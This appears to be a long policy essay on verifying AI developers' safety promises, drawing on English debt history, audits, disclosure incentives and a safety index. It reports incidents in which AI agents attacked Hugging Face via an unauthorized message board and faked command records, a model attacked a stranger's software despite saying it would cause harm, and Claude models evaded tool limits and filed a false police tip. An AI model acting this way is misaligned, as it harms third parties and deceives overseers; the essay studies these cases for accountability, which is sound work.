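| Reviewer under Anthropic's policy | Anthropic chooses, its trust approves | The full risk report | METR published its review in November | A favourable review |
| Proposed professional auditors | Usually the developer | Records, systems and staff | A public opinion on private evidence | A clean opinion |

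### Six days at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face is the most detailed look outsiders have had inside a developer after an accident. OpenAI had been testing agents that were supposed to work in isolation. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, went to OpenAI's premises to find out what the agents had done and why.

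OpenAI first invited them for two days. After they raised questions about how it had assembled the data, and then about what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them many more transcripts. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. The final set of about 1,300 covered nearly every agent that had used the unauthorized message board. METR checked this by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

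METR could then establish that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. It judged from the agents' recorded reasoning that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, and were less interested in stealing the answers. It also found faked records of commands in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, all of them small experiments. Hugging Face could see the intrusion on its own servers, but it could not have learned any of this from them.

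OpenAI also set limits on the inquiry. The inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, planned repairs, or how training had produced the behaviour. Those subjects matter most to someone who wants to know whether the behaviour will happen again. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should cover them and might take weeks or months.

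The transcripts were too long for METR's three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5 percent of the attacking agents. METR caught its AI assistants making mistakes and describing the attackers too kindly, and wrote that it could not rule out deliberate deception. An evaluator with models from several developers could compare their readings, though the models might all miss the same things.

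### The UK institute investigates its own test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. In July 2026, it was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and other models. It had given the models access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project.

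The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute disclosed the incident a week later. It was now investigating a failure it was partly responsible for. It has since tightened its security and is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

The institute's access allowed Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) to run an unusual experiment, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They stopped the recorded test just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer. With several edits in place, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample,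 even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked despite having said that doing so would cause harm.

An evaluator who could only ask Mythos 5 questions would have been reassured. The institute could not explain why the model's answers didn't match its behavior. The researchers suspected that Anthropic's safety training had worked better for direct questions than for long tasks, and wrote that testing this would require detailed information about the training. METR's inquiry also stopped where it needed information about training, and OpenAI redacted some background on how it had trained its internal model. These bodies therefore find it much harder to check a developer's promises about how it trains its models than its promises about what a finished model does.

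Outside scrutiny can be useful even before the evaluator has read anything. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The next month, while gathering material to share with METR, it noticed transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might eventually have noticed the gap without METR, but it hadn't when it announced its results.

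### Permission to publish

Before its inquiry started, METR secured the right to describe the inquiry's scope and terms, whatever OpenAI thought of the findings. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report had more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to thirty, so METR paraphrased others.

OpenAI could have removed important material from the report. To address this risk, the two organizations included a statement on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore learn whether something important is missing without learning what it is, but they still have to trust METR's judgment of what counts as important.

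METR wanted developers to keep inviting investigators after serious accidents. It writes that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The Bank of England also had to stay on good terms with the government it was supposed to restrain. But the government usually needed the Bank's money when the Bank's charter came up for renewal, while OpenAI can manage without METR, with some damage to its reputation.

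A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, gets after an American plane crash. The board can compel companies to hand over evidence, and it publishes its own conclusions. It can't ground a fleet, but the aviation regulator can act on the board's findings. It makes sense to separate investigation from punishment, since companies are likely to be more open with investigators who don't also fine them.

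UK AISI also relies on voluntary cooperation, but it has published unfavorable findings about developers' models. In September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. For the Mythos 5 inquiry, UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. Anthropic published its separate analysis on the same day, so outsiders could compare two accounts of the same events.

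The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, and the British institute jointly tested one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it worse at hacking than the leading American models. A government has little reason to hide that result, so its willingness to publish bad news about an American developer that it wants to win the AI race would be a much better test.

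### Who chooses the examiner

Professional auditing would make outside review routine. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his co-authors proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that developers already allow, and the highest would be strong enough to support a treaty between rival states. Auditors would examine a company's records and practices as well as its models, so they might be able to check what METR and the British institute could not.

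A common worry about outside audits is that companies pick and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others re-check some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much the source of the pay mattered by itself. It is also far easier to re-check a smoke reading than a judgment about whether an AI model is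 dangerous.

METR avoids part of this problem by refusing fees, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. Anthropic promises a reviewer who is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested" for models that cross its research threshold. The company chooses the reviewer, and its oversight trust must approve the choice. This is better than leaving the choice to management alone, but the board can amend the policy that requires the trust's approval.

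Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but they depend on ministers. In 2025 the British government changed "safety" to "security" in its institute's name, and the American government dropped "safety" from its institute's name. Both governments also changed their institutes' priorities, and neither needed the consent of developers or the public. A foreign regulator that relies on the British institute's tests therefore depends on British ministers continuing to support them.

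### When nobody signs

None of these evaluators has power over a developer comparable to the Bank's control of the government's cash. METR's November review may well have influenced Anthropic's decision, five days later, that it had met its research threshold. But Anthropic's policy does not require a reviewer's approval before a release.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Friday, but an outside evaluator has found something worrying and needs two more weeks to be sure. Today, the developer usually releases the model on Friday anyway. If the release required the evaluator's signature, the developer would have to wait until the evaluator signed. The evaluator would not have to prove that the model was dangerous or persuade anyone to punish the company.

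Hospitals or insurers could create this effect without a new law by refusing to deal with any model that lacked a clean audit. Anthropic writes in its policy that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties judged whether developers' safety arguments were adequate, and that auditors might start on a voluntary basis. One drawback of a signature rule is that a slow or overcautious auditor could hold up harmless models, so the developer would need somewhere to appeal. The auditor would also need protection from the developer, because the rule would do little to protect outsiders if management could dismiss an auditor who refused to sign and hire one who would.

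## What people far away can check

METR's investigators visited OpenAI's offices three times to find out what its agents had done. Hardly anyone else who relies on a developer's promises could do the same. For most of European history, people who wanted to keep watch on a ruler had a similar problem, because many of them lived days or weeks of travel away from him.

### Distance and assemblies

Stasavage (2010), in *When Distance Mattered*, argues that most of Europe lacked strong representative assemblies before the nineteenth century because travel and communication were expensive. Many scholars believe such assemblies helped rulers to tax and borrow, but an assembly that met often and monitored the ruler's spending was much easier to maintain in a small territory.

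Suppose a town's deputy can ride 40 kilometres a day. A round trip to the capital takes him four days if the town is 80 kilometres away and thirty days if it is 600 kilometres away. If an assembly meets twice a year to review the ruler's accounts, he has to travel for eight days a year from the nearer town or sixty from the farther one. The farther town may well prefer to grant a tax for ten years and keep its deputy at home, but then nobody from that town checks what happens to the money.

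Stasavage tested the idea using a new data set on European assemblies and digital maps of state boundaries at several dates between 1250 and 1750. He found that a state's size strongly affected the form of representation it had. Møller (2017), in *State Formation, Regime Change, and Economic Development*, notes that the assemblies of Württemberg, Austria and England met far more often than those of France and Denmark.

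France fits the theory well, but Denmark proper was smaller than England, so distance was clearly not the only influence. Some of the causation could also run the other way, if rulers without an assembly to restrain them found it easier to conquer their neighbours.

A regulator in Nairobi can download a developer's safety report as quickly as one in San Francisco, but neither can open the company's records. Anyone who could would still have to read them, and even METR needed AI models to get through OpenAI's transcripts. Checking still takes so much work that most people have to rely on someone closer to the company to do it.

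### Lenders who complained

Many of the English government's early lenders lived close to it. More than 1,200 people subscribed to the loan that founded the Bank of England in 1694, and most lived in or near London. They could walk to the Exchequer to ask about a late payment, and from there to Parliament to complain. A weekly paper had been printing share prices since 1692.

Murphy (2013), in *Demanding ‘credible commitment’*, accepts that North and Weingast explain reasonably well how lenders came to trust the state in the long run, but thinks they missed the difficulties along the way. She holds that the new government's promises were at first no more credible than those of earlier governments. Tax revenue fell short, payments were late, and creditors had to press for what the law already entitled them to.

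The government's dealings in the late 1690s support her argument. In 1697 it offered 140,000 lottery tickets at £10 each, with a duty on malt to pay the holders. It sold 1,763 of them, a little over 1 percent, and used the rest as money to pay its bills. It also resisted the claims of bankers who had lost money in the Stop of the Exchequer. They won their case in the House of Lords in 1700, after which Parliament settled the debt for about half the principal.

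According to Murphy, lenders themselves helped make the government's promises credible. When they doubted the government, they held it to account through print and direct action, including petitions. This could raise b, the later loss from a breach, because people who read that the government was paying late might refuse its next loan. Many of those who complained supported the new system of public borrowing, so the government could not easily dismiss them as Jacobites.

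But the government sometimes staged what lenders could see. From 1696 it issued Exchequer bills, a kind of paper money that holders could exchange for coin, and it wanted them to trade at full value. Officials and contractors came under pressure to subscribe to the fund that cashed the bills, while the government secretly bought off others so it could pretend that nobody was selling at a discount. A merchant who judged the government's credit by the price of its bills would have trusted it more than it deserved.

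Payment itself was harder to fake. Over the eighteenth century the Bank of England took over the management of most of the national debt, and from 1734 holders came to its public halls in Threadneedle Street to sell their stock or collect their interest. A widow with £200 of stock might know nothing about the yield of the malt tax, but twice a year she could watch a clerk pay her and the people ahead of her in the queue. From this she could learn only that the government was paying now. Holders of Charles II's repayment orders could have seen much the same thing in December 1671, shortly before he suspended payment on them.

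### What the Dutch could learn

By about 1750 foreigners held roughly a seventh of the British national debt, according to the historian P. G. M. Dickson, and most of them were Dutch. They could not collect their interest in person, so they appointed agents in London to do it. They also followed London share prices, which the broker John Castaing began publishing twice a week in the late 1690s. These prices reached Amsterdam by mail boat.

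The economist Peter Koudijs studied English shares that traded in Amsterdam in the 1770s and 1780s. When bad weather held up the boats that carried news from London, the share prices moved much less, which suggests that Dutch investors were reacting largely to that news. They learned it a few days late, but most of it was the same news that Londoners had.

A Dutch investor in British government debt could tell whether his interest had arrived, even if he knew nothing else about British politics. It is harder for a distant user to check whether an AI developer has kept a safety promise, because a barely tested model can look the same as a thoroughly tested one until something goes wrong.

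### Statements and costly signals

A careless developer can publish the same safety statement as a careful one. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a theoretical paper in political science, starts from the problem that people cannot credibly reveal what they privately know when others know they have a reason to mislead. Words alone then carry little information, but an action can carry more if a bluffer would lose too much by taking it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how easily someone can send a signal without doing the thing it stands for.

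Suppose half of all developers are careful. If every careful developer publishes a safety pledge and 80 percent of careless ones do too, a developer with a pledge has a 56 percent chance of being careful, only slightly above the original 50 percent. Suppose instead that 80 percent of careful developers would accept an expensive delay, but only 10 percent of careless ones would. A developer that accepts the delay then has an 89 percent chance of being careful.

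Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in a 2023 study for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down. They distinguish four kinds by when the loss occurs.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Current example |
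|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model |
| Instalment costs | Again and again in the future | Anthropic's risk reports every three to six months |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the money | Anthropic's new system for stopping models that try to escape a test |

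Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built after the incidents of the summer. This program monitors for a model aggressively probing its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Building it cost money, but Anthropic may recover some of that if it can run more tests with fewer people watching.

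A company's sacrifice for safety can help distant outsiders judge its commitment only if they can see what it gave up. Nobody outside Anthropic knew when it had meant to start training its next model, so the public has only Amodei's word that training began six weeks late. A company careless about safety could announce a delay that its engineers needed anyway. OpenAI gave up less in its undertakings to the attorneys general, but anyone can read them, and the attorneys general can go to court over them.

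A public commitment constrains a company only to the extent that dropping it brings a penalty. Anthropic, for example, drew loud complaints from its critics when it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but in July it still came first in the best-known public ranking of developers' safety practices.

### What developers publish about themselves

Most of what outsiders know about a particular model comes from its system card, where the developer describes its tests and their results. Anthropic publishes one with each new model, in addition to its regular risk reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues tried out the risk report format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They judged there to be a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with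 an internal review and one by METR, so readers could see where reviewers with more access disagreed with it.

The public versions of later reports are partly redacted. For its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic planned to show the redacted text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. This is sensible because some details would help an attacker, but public readers learn only that someone else has checked the redactions.

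Companies also publish accounts of things that went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Others got round restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits on a web-fetching tool.

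Anthropic set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and wrote in a Philadelphia police form that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page gave no description of a killer.

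The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on Wednesday 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in their records, where it had been marked as spam and never passed to detectives. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Press accounts gave the delay as two months, but 81 days passed between the tip and Anthropic's notice.

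For those 81 days the police had the tip in their files but no way to connect it to a test. Only Anthropic could do that, so without its disclosure the public would probably never have known. The rest of the report is harder to check. Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Readers mostly have to accept its judgment that the actions had minimal effect. Philadelphia is an exception because the police confirmed what happened.

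The fourth break-in that Anthropic found while gathering transcripts for METR happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it later still, on 9 September, more than seven months after releasing the finished model. Anthropic didn't know about the break-in in February, so people who read the system card then to decide whether to trust Opus 4.6 could not have learned that an early version had broken into a real system.

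Asking companies to be more honest won't easily remove that kind of delay. In Anthropic's wider search, an automated first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, more than any group of people could have read in a reasonable time. Better monitoring can shorten the delay, and Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

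### Employees who speak up

An employee may notice a broken promise months before the company publishes anything. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that only two of nine developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details of their policies or published related information, such as an anonymous hotline. The better policies offer several ways to report a concern and cover subjects such as breaches of the safety framework, but even the leading companies scored at or near zero on how they will investigate a complaint.

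A company can also have a good policy and still treat its critics badly. The institute's reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit paperwork to take back shares that former staff had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after journalists published them.

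Whistleblowers' warnings reach distant outsiders slowly, if at all. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not directly protect those who tell a newspaper. A foreign regulator therefore depends on a Californian official to pass on a warning.

### A public scorecard

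The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, tries to do some of this checking for the public. Its July 2026 index assessed nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The overall grade is an average across the six areas.

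| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Information sharing | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B− | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B− | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F | F |
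| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D− | F | F |

(The index gives OpenAI a C+ in its discussion of the results but a C in its table. The C looks right, because a C+ starts at 2.3.) "Existential safety" covers whether a company has a plausible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and the reviewers thought no company had one.

The reviewers also criticised the four leading companies for weakening or dropping promises to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

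The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. This is the index's main weakness, and everything else that outsiders compile from public documents shares it. The institute also cannot assess how well companies protect model weights, because they rarely disclose this. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any model behaves in use. Evidence collection ended a few weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the grades do not reflect the attack.

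Two of the 37 indicators are open to a different objection. One is whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire, and the other is whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised. A company could reasonably decline to sign and still test its models well. Two indicators can't account for the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but a company near a grade boundary might have grounds to complain.

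The index is probably most useful for comparing a company with its own past, since most indicators stay the same between editions. A foreign regulator with two staff can use it to see that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and stopped answering the questionnaire, and can then ask why.

### Whether candour costs more than silence

A developer that finds an embarrassing incident in its records can work out roughly what silence is worth. Let D be the cost of disclosing the incident, S the cost if it comes out after the company has kept quiet, and q the chance that it does. Silence is cheaper when

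q · S < D.

If disclosing an incident would do a company 10 units of harm and being caught hiding it would do 50, the company does better by keeping quiet as long as the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. The chance of anyone discovering the false murder tip must have been tiny, so its disclosure is fairly good evidence of candour. The chance was high for the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim could see the intrusion itself. OpenAI's disclosure of that attack is therefore weaker evidence about what it would do with a secret that only it could find.

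Disclosure has clearly caused problems for developers. Anthropic's October report led to a public rebuke from the police and headlines about a murder case, and European officials are preparing to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over break-ins that both companies had disclosed. But Anthropic sold its shares to the public less than six weeks after the report, so investors evidently tolerated it. Silence can also hurt a company. California's complaint against OpenAI draws on the fact that the company told investigators about more incidents than it had made public. Silence also lowers a company's score in the safety index. If Anthropic had received an F for information sharing and its other grades had stayed the same, its overall score would have dropped by at least half a point, putting it behind OpenAI.

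Critics inside a company can also face consequences. Toner was a director of OpenAI when she and her co-authors published their study of costly signals, which compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's restraint. *The New York Times* reported that Altman rebuked her for it, saying it could harm the company while regulators were investigating. Weeks later she voted to dismiss him, and she lost her board seat when he returned.

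Counting penalties can't show whether a company loses less by hiding incidents or by disclosing them, because a company that successfully hides an incident never appears in the count. It probably loses less by staying silent about small incidents that only it could detect, and by disclosing those a victim is likely to notice. It may lose least by not looking for incidents at all. A company that never searched its transcripts would have had no false tip to report, and could truthfully have said, if asked, that it knew of none.

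American aviation rules partly address this. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a flight rule can usually avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it to a programme run by NASA within ten days of when the pilot knew, or should have known, of the violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. Under a similar rule, a developer that told the Philadelphia police within days of the tip would have had some protection, while one that took 81 days would have had to show that reasonable monitoring could not have found the tip sooner.

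## Where debt and safety promises differ, with three promises tested

A lender knew how much was due and when, so he could easily tell whether the king had missed a payment. Checking whether an AI developer has kept a safety promise can mean searching thousands of transcripts. Safety promises differ from debts in three other ways too, and some of these four differences weaken the comparison with England more than others.

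### Breaches that nobody sees

A king who fails to repay a loan harms the lender by that very act, but a developer can break a safety promise without causing visible harm. It can skip a promised test and release a model that turns out to be harmless, or it can run every test and still have an accident. If one in fifty models released without a promised test causes visible harm, outsiders who look only for accidents will miss 49 out of 50 breaches.

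Let v be the chance that outsiders learn of a breach. The condition for keeping a promise then becomes

g ≤ v · b · d/(1 − d).

With g = 8, b = 1 and d = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19v, so the promise holds only if v is at least 42 percent. If v is 2 percent, the right-hand side falls to 0.38, and the developer would break its promise even for a gain of 0.4, a twentieth as large.

Even people with full access can be unsure what happened, as METR was about Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky explained why tests for weapons knowledge are ambiguous too. The ideal test would be to give novices a laboratory and the model and count how many could make a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it, so evaluators set easier tasks instead. A dangerous model may fail these because the testers prompted it badly, and a harmless one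 may pass because its training data included similar answers.

The comparison still holds despite this difference, but the feature that matters most changes. Unlike English lenders, people relying on a safety promise need someone inside the company. They are also better off with promises about actions, such as running a named test and keeping the records, than with a promise that models will be safe, because an evaluator can check the records within a week.

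### People who never agreed to the risk

A merchant who distrusted the king could refuse to lend or, after 1688, ask for 14 percent interest. Refusing also punished the king, and the merchant lost very little by it. The public can't refuse the risk from a dangerous model and receives no premium for bearing it.

This difference seriously weakens the comparison, because England's promises were credible in large part because lenders could refuse to lend. For AI developers, someone else has to impose the penalty, usually a government. Credibility is also worth less to people who never chose the risk. A lender may sensibly accept a 5 percent chance of default if the interest rate is high enough. A hospital patient has not agreed to any such trade, so even a promise the developer is certain to keep may allow too much danger.

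The public is more like the Londoners who paid the early Stuarts' forced loans than like the later lenders. Parliament responded to those loans with the Petition of Right of 1628, which declared that the king could not compel anyone to lend without Parliament's consent. Charles I accepted the petition, then governed without a parliament for eleven years and found other ways to take money. The forced lenders needed a limit on what the king could impose on them and a body that met often enough to enforce it. The equivalent for AI would be a law limiting how much risk a developer may impose on others, whatever the developer has promised.

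### Catastrophes that happen once

Lenders who lost money in 1672 could lend less the next time, or lend to someone else, and the bankers eventually got part of their principal back. A pandemic started with a model's help could not be settled that way, and the developer responsible might no longer exist to be punished.

Developers do make smaller promises repeatedly. Anthropic has promised the public two to four risk reports a year, and outsiders can track whether they arrive on time and include bad news. But outsiders would learn little from that record about what a developer would do when it has a dangerous model ready and a rival is a week behind, just as lenders learned little from the Exchequer's punctual payments in the late 1660s about whether it would pay in 1672.

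The comparison with debt is therefore a poor guide to reputation and to penalties imposed after an accident. It is still a good guide to vetoes, which take effect before the harm. Penalties can also help if developers face them for skipping a test, whether or not an accident follows.

### Rivals who break their promises

William III lost nothing by paying his lenders, even if Louis XIV cheated his own. He may have gained, since money that was no longer safe in Paris could go to London. Keeping his word also helped him borrow for his army.

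A developer that delays a model can fall behind one that doesn't, so English history is a poor guide to promises to pause. It applies better to promises to publish test results or protect model weights, because publishing results gives up little of a company's lead and protecting weights stops rivals from stealing it.

Amodei's figures give a rough idea of how much rivals affect what a company will promise. He wants the law to keep a new frontier model from helping to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has promised only 14 days on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to investors and the race. If that is right, Anthropic will wait only about a sixth to a quarter as long on its own as it would if its rivals had to wait too. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its 14-day period.

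### When a missed payment is excusable

Lenders sometimes forgave kings who defaulted. In 1988 the economists Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck argued that lenders distinguish excusable default from repudiation. A default is excusable if it follows a disaster that both sides had in mind when they made the loan, and the lenders will lend again. A king who could pay but prefers to keep the money has repudiated his debt, and lenders refuse him new loans.

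Suppose a merchant who can earn a safe 4 percent lends to a king whose harvest fails one year in ten. Both understand that after a failed harvest the king will repay only half of what he owes. On a loan of £1,000, the merchant must charge about 9.5 percent to match his safe return. He then receives £1,095 in nine years out of ten and £547 in the other, an average of £1,040. The king pays more in good years but keeps some money to buy grain after a bad harvest. Neither has any reason to end the arrangement when a harvest fails.

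Philip II of Spain put such exceptions in writing. In *Risk Sharing with the Monarch*, Drelichman and Voth (2013) found hundreds of his loan contracts in which the value and due date depended on events such as the arrival of the silver fleets. A fleet's arrival is a good trigger because bankers can verify it and the king gains nothing by preventing it. Philip also stopped payment several times when the contracts didn't allow it. According to the paper, those defaults were probably excusable too, because they followed misfortunes that nobody had thought to write into a contract.

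Charles II gave a similar excuse in 1672, saying that his neighbours were arming. Some lenders may have accepted it, which would help explain why his credit recovered within a few years. But he had secretly agreed to join the war he was arming for, and an excuse is much weaker when the promiser can bring about the circumstances it relies on.

Safety promises need exceptions as well. Suppose a company has promised to keep each new model from the public for 60 days while testers examine it. On the tenth day, criminals start exploiting a flaw in hospital software, and the new model can write the repair. If the promise has no exception, the company must either withhold the repair or break its promise. If it breaks the promise, even for this good reason, outsiders will find it harder to object when it later does so without one.

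Some exceptions remove almost all of a promise. Under its first framework, in 2024, Google would pause further deployment or development "or implement additional protocols" if safeguards were not ready. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He may mean it, but only he and his colleagues can know whether they believe that.

The promiser should not judge its own exceptions, because it will be most tempted to claim an emergency when keeping the promise would hurt it most. A separate body can judge them without making the company wait for permission in a real emergency. The company could act at once, tell the body the same day, and lose the exception after 14 days unless the body confirmed it. William's customs duties similarly lapsed unless Parliament renewed them. Acting first only suits steps that a company can reverse,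 so the body would have to agree before a company published a model's weights.

A government agency might fill this role, though companies will worry about how it would use its power. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's wish for a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" when the government blocks a model. This is a reasonable request from a company that lost two models to export controls for 19 days in June. Lifland replies that the science of risk is too immature to avoid disputed judgments, but he would rather the government make them than the companies.

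### Exceptions that depend on rivals

A rival's carelessness is a much worse trigger than a silver fleet, because developers hide most of their safety work from one another and a company that races can push its rivals into racing too.

OpenAI's exception at least begins with a public event, another developer's release of a high-risk system. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on evidence about its competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this evidence and have to use its judgment. One of these promises applies only if every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case for its safety. If there were four such competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being able to make that case, the chance that all four could would be only 41 percent. Even if they all could, Anthropic would still have to find that out.

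A stricter promise would reverse the burden of proof, so that the company would hold back unless it could show an outside body that a careless rival was about to overtake it. This would protect the public when the evidence was unclear, but it would also penalize a careful company whose rival publishes nothing. That is a real drawback if the rival is a secretive laboratory in another country.

Companies could instead promise to slow down for as long as the others do. In the earlier example of two developers, each gets 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 4 if it races while the other holds back. Let these be monthly amounts, and let the race last T months. A developer that secretly races gets 4 a month until the other notices after m months, and 2 a month after that. It does better by cheating if

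4m + 2(T − m) > 3T,

which simplifies to m > T/2. In a two-year race, the agreement survives if each company can detect cheating within a year. In a six-month race it has to do so within three months, and a risk report every three to six months would often come too late.

On 29 September 2026, six developers signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A shared promise is better than six separate ones because no company falls behind by keeping it if the others keep it too. But the accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Amodei, it also encourages steps similar to the embedded evaluators he has proposed.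 If all six companies had such evaluators, and they could report a breach to the other signatories, m might fall from months to weeks.

### Three promises tested

The table below rates three promises on the features that mattered in England. "Strong" means the feature would probably hold in a close race, "partial" means it would help but a determined company could evade it, and "weak" means it would make little difference. The first column describes Anthropic's pledge as it stood before February 2026. The last describes a law that does not exist, so its ratings assume Congress enacts the wait and the embedded evaluators as Amodei outlined them.

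| Feature | Pause when safeguards lag (2023) | Publish and follow a framework (California) | Wait 60 to 90 days (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Weak: Anthropic's board could drop the pledge, and did | Partial: only legislators can remove the duty, but the company can rewrite the framework | Strong: only Congress could repeal the wait |
| Interests | Partial: many staff wanted the pledge, but they and investors stood to lose from a long pause | Partial: the duty is cheap to keep, but some in Washington want to override state laws | Partial: leading developers favour common rules, but few politicians have backed them |
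| Penalties | Weak: critics complained | Weak: $1 million at most per violation | Unknown: a bill would have to set them |
| Outside bodies | Weak: no outsider had to agree that safeguards were ready | Partial: the attorney general can sue, but no auditor has to check | Strong: evaluators would work inside every frontier developer |
| Visibility | Partial: anyone could read the pledge, but few could check the tests | Partial: the framework is public, but most of the work it covers is not | Weak: the public cannot see which models a company's researchers use |

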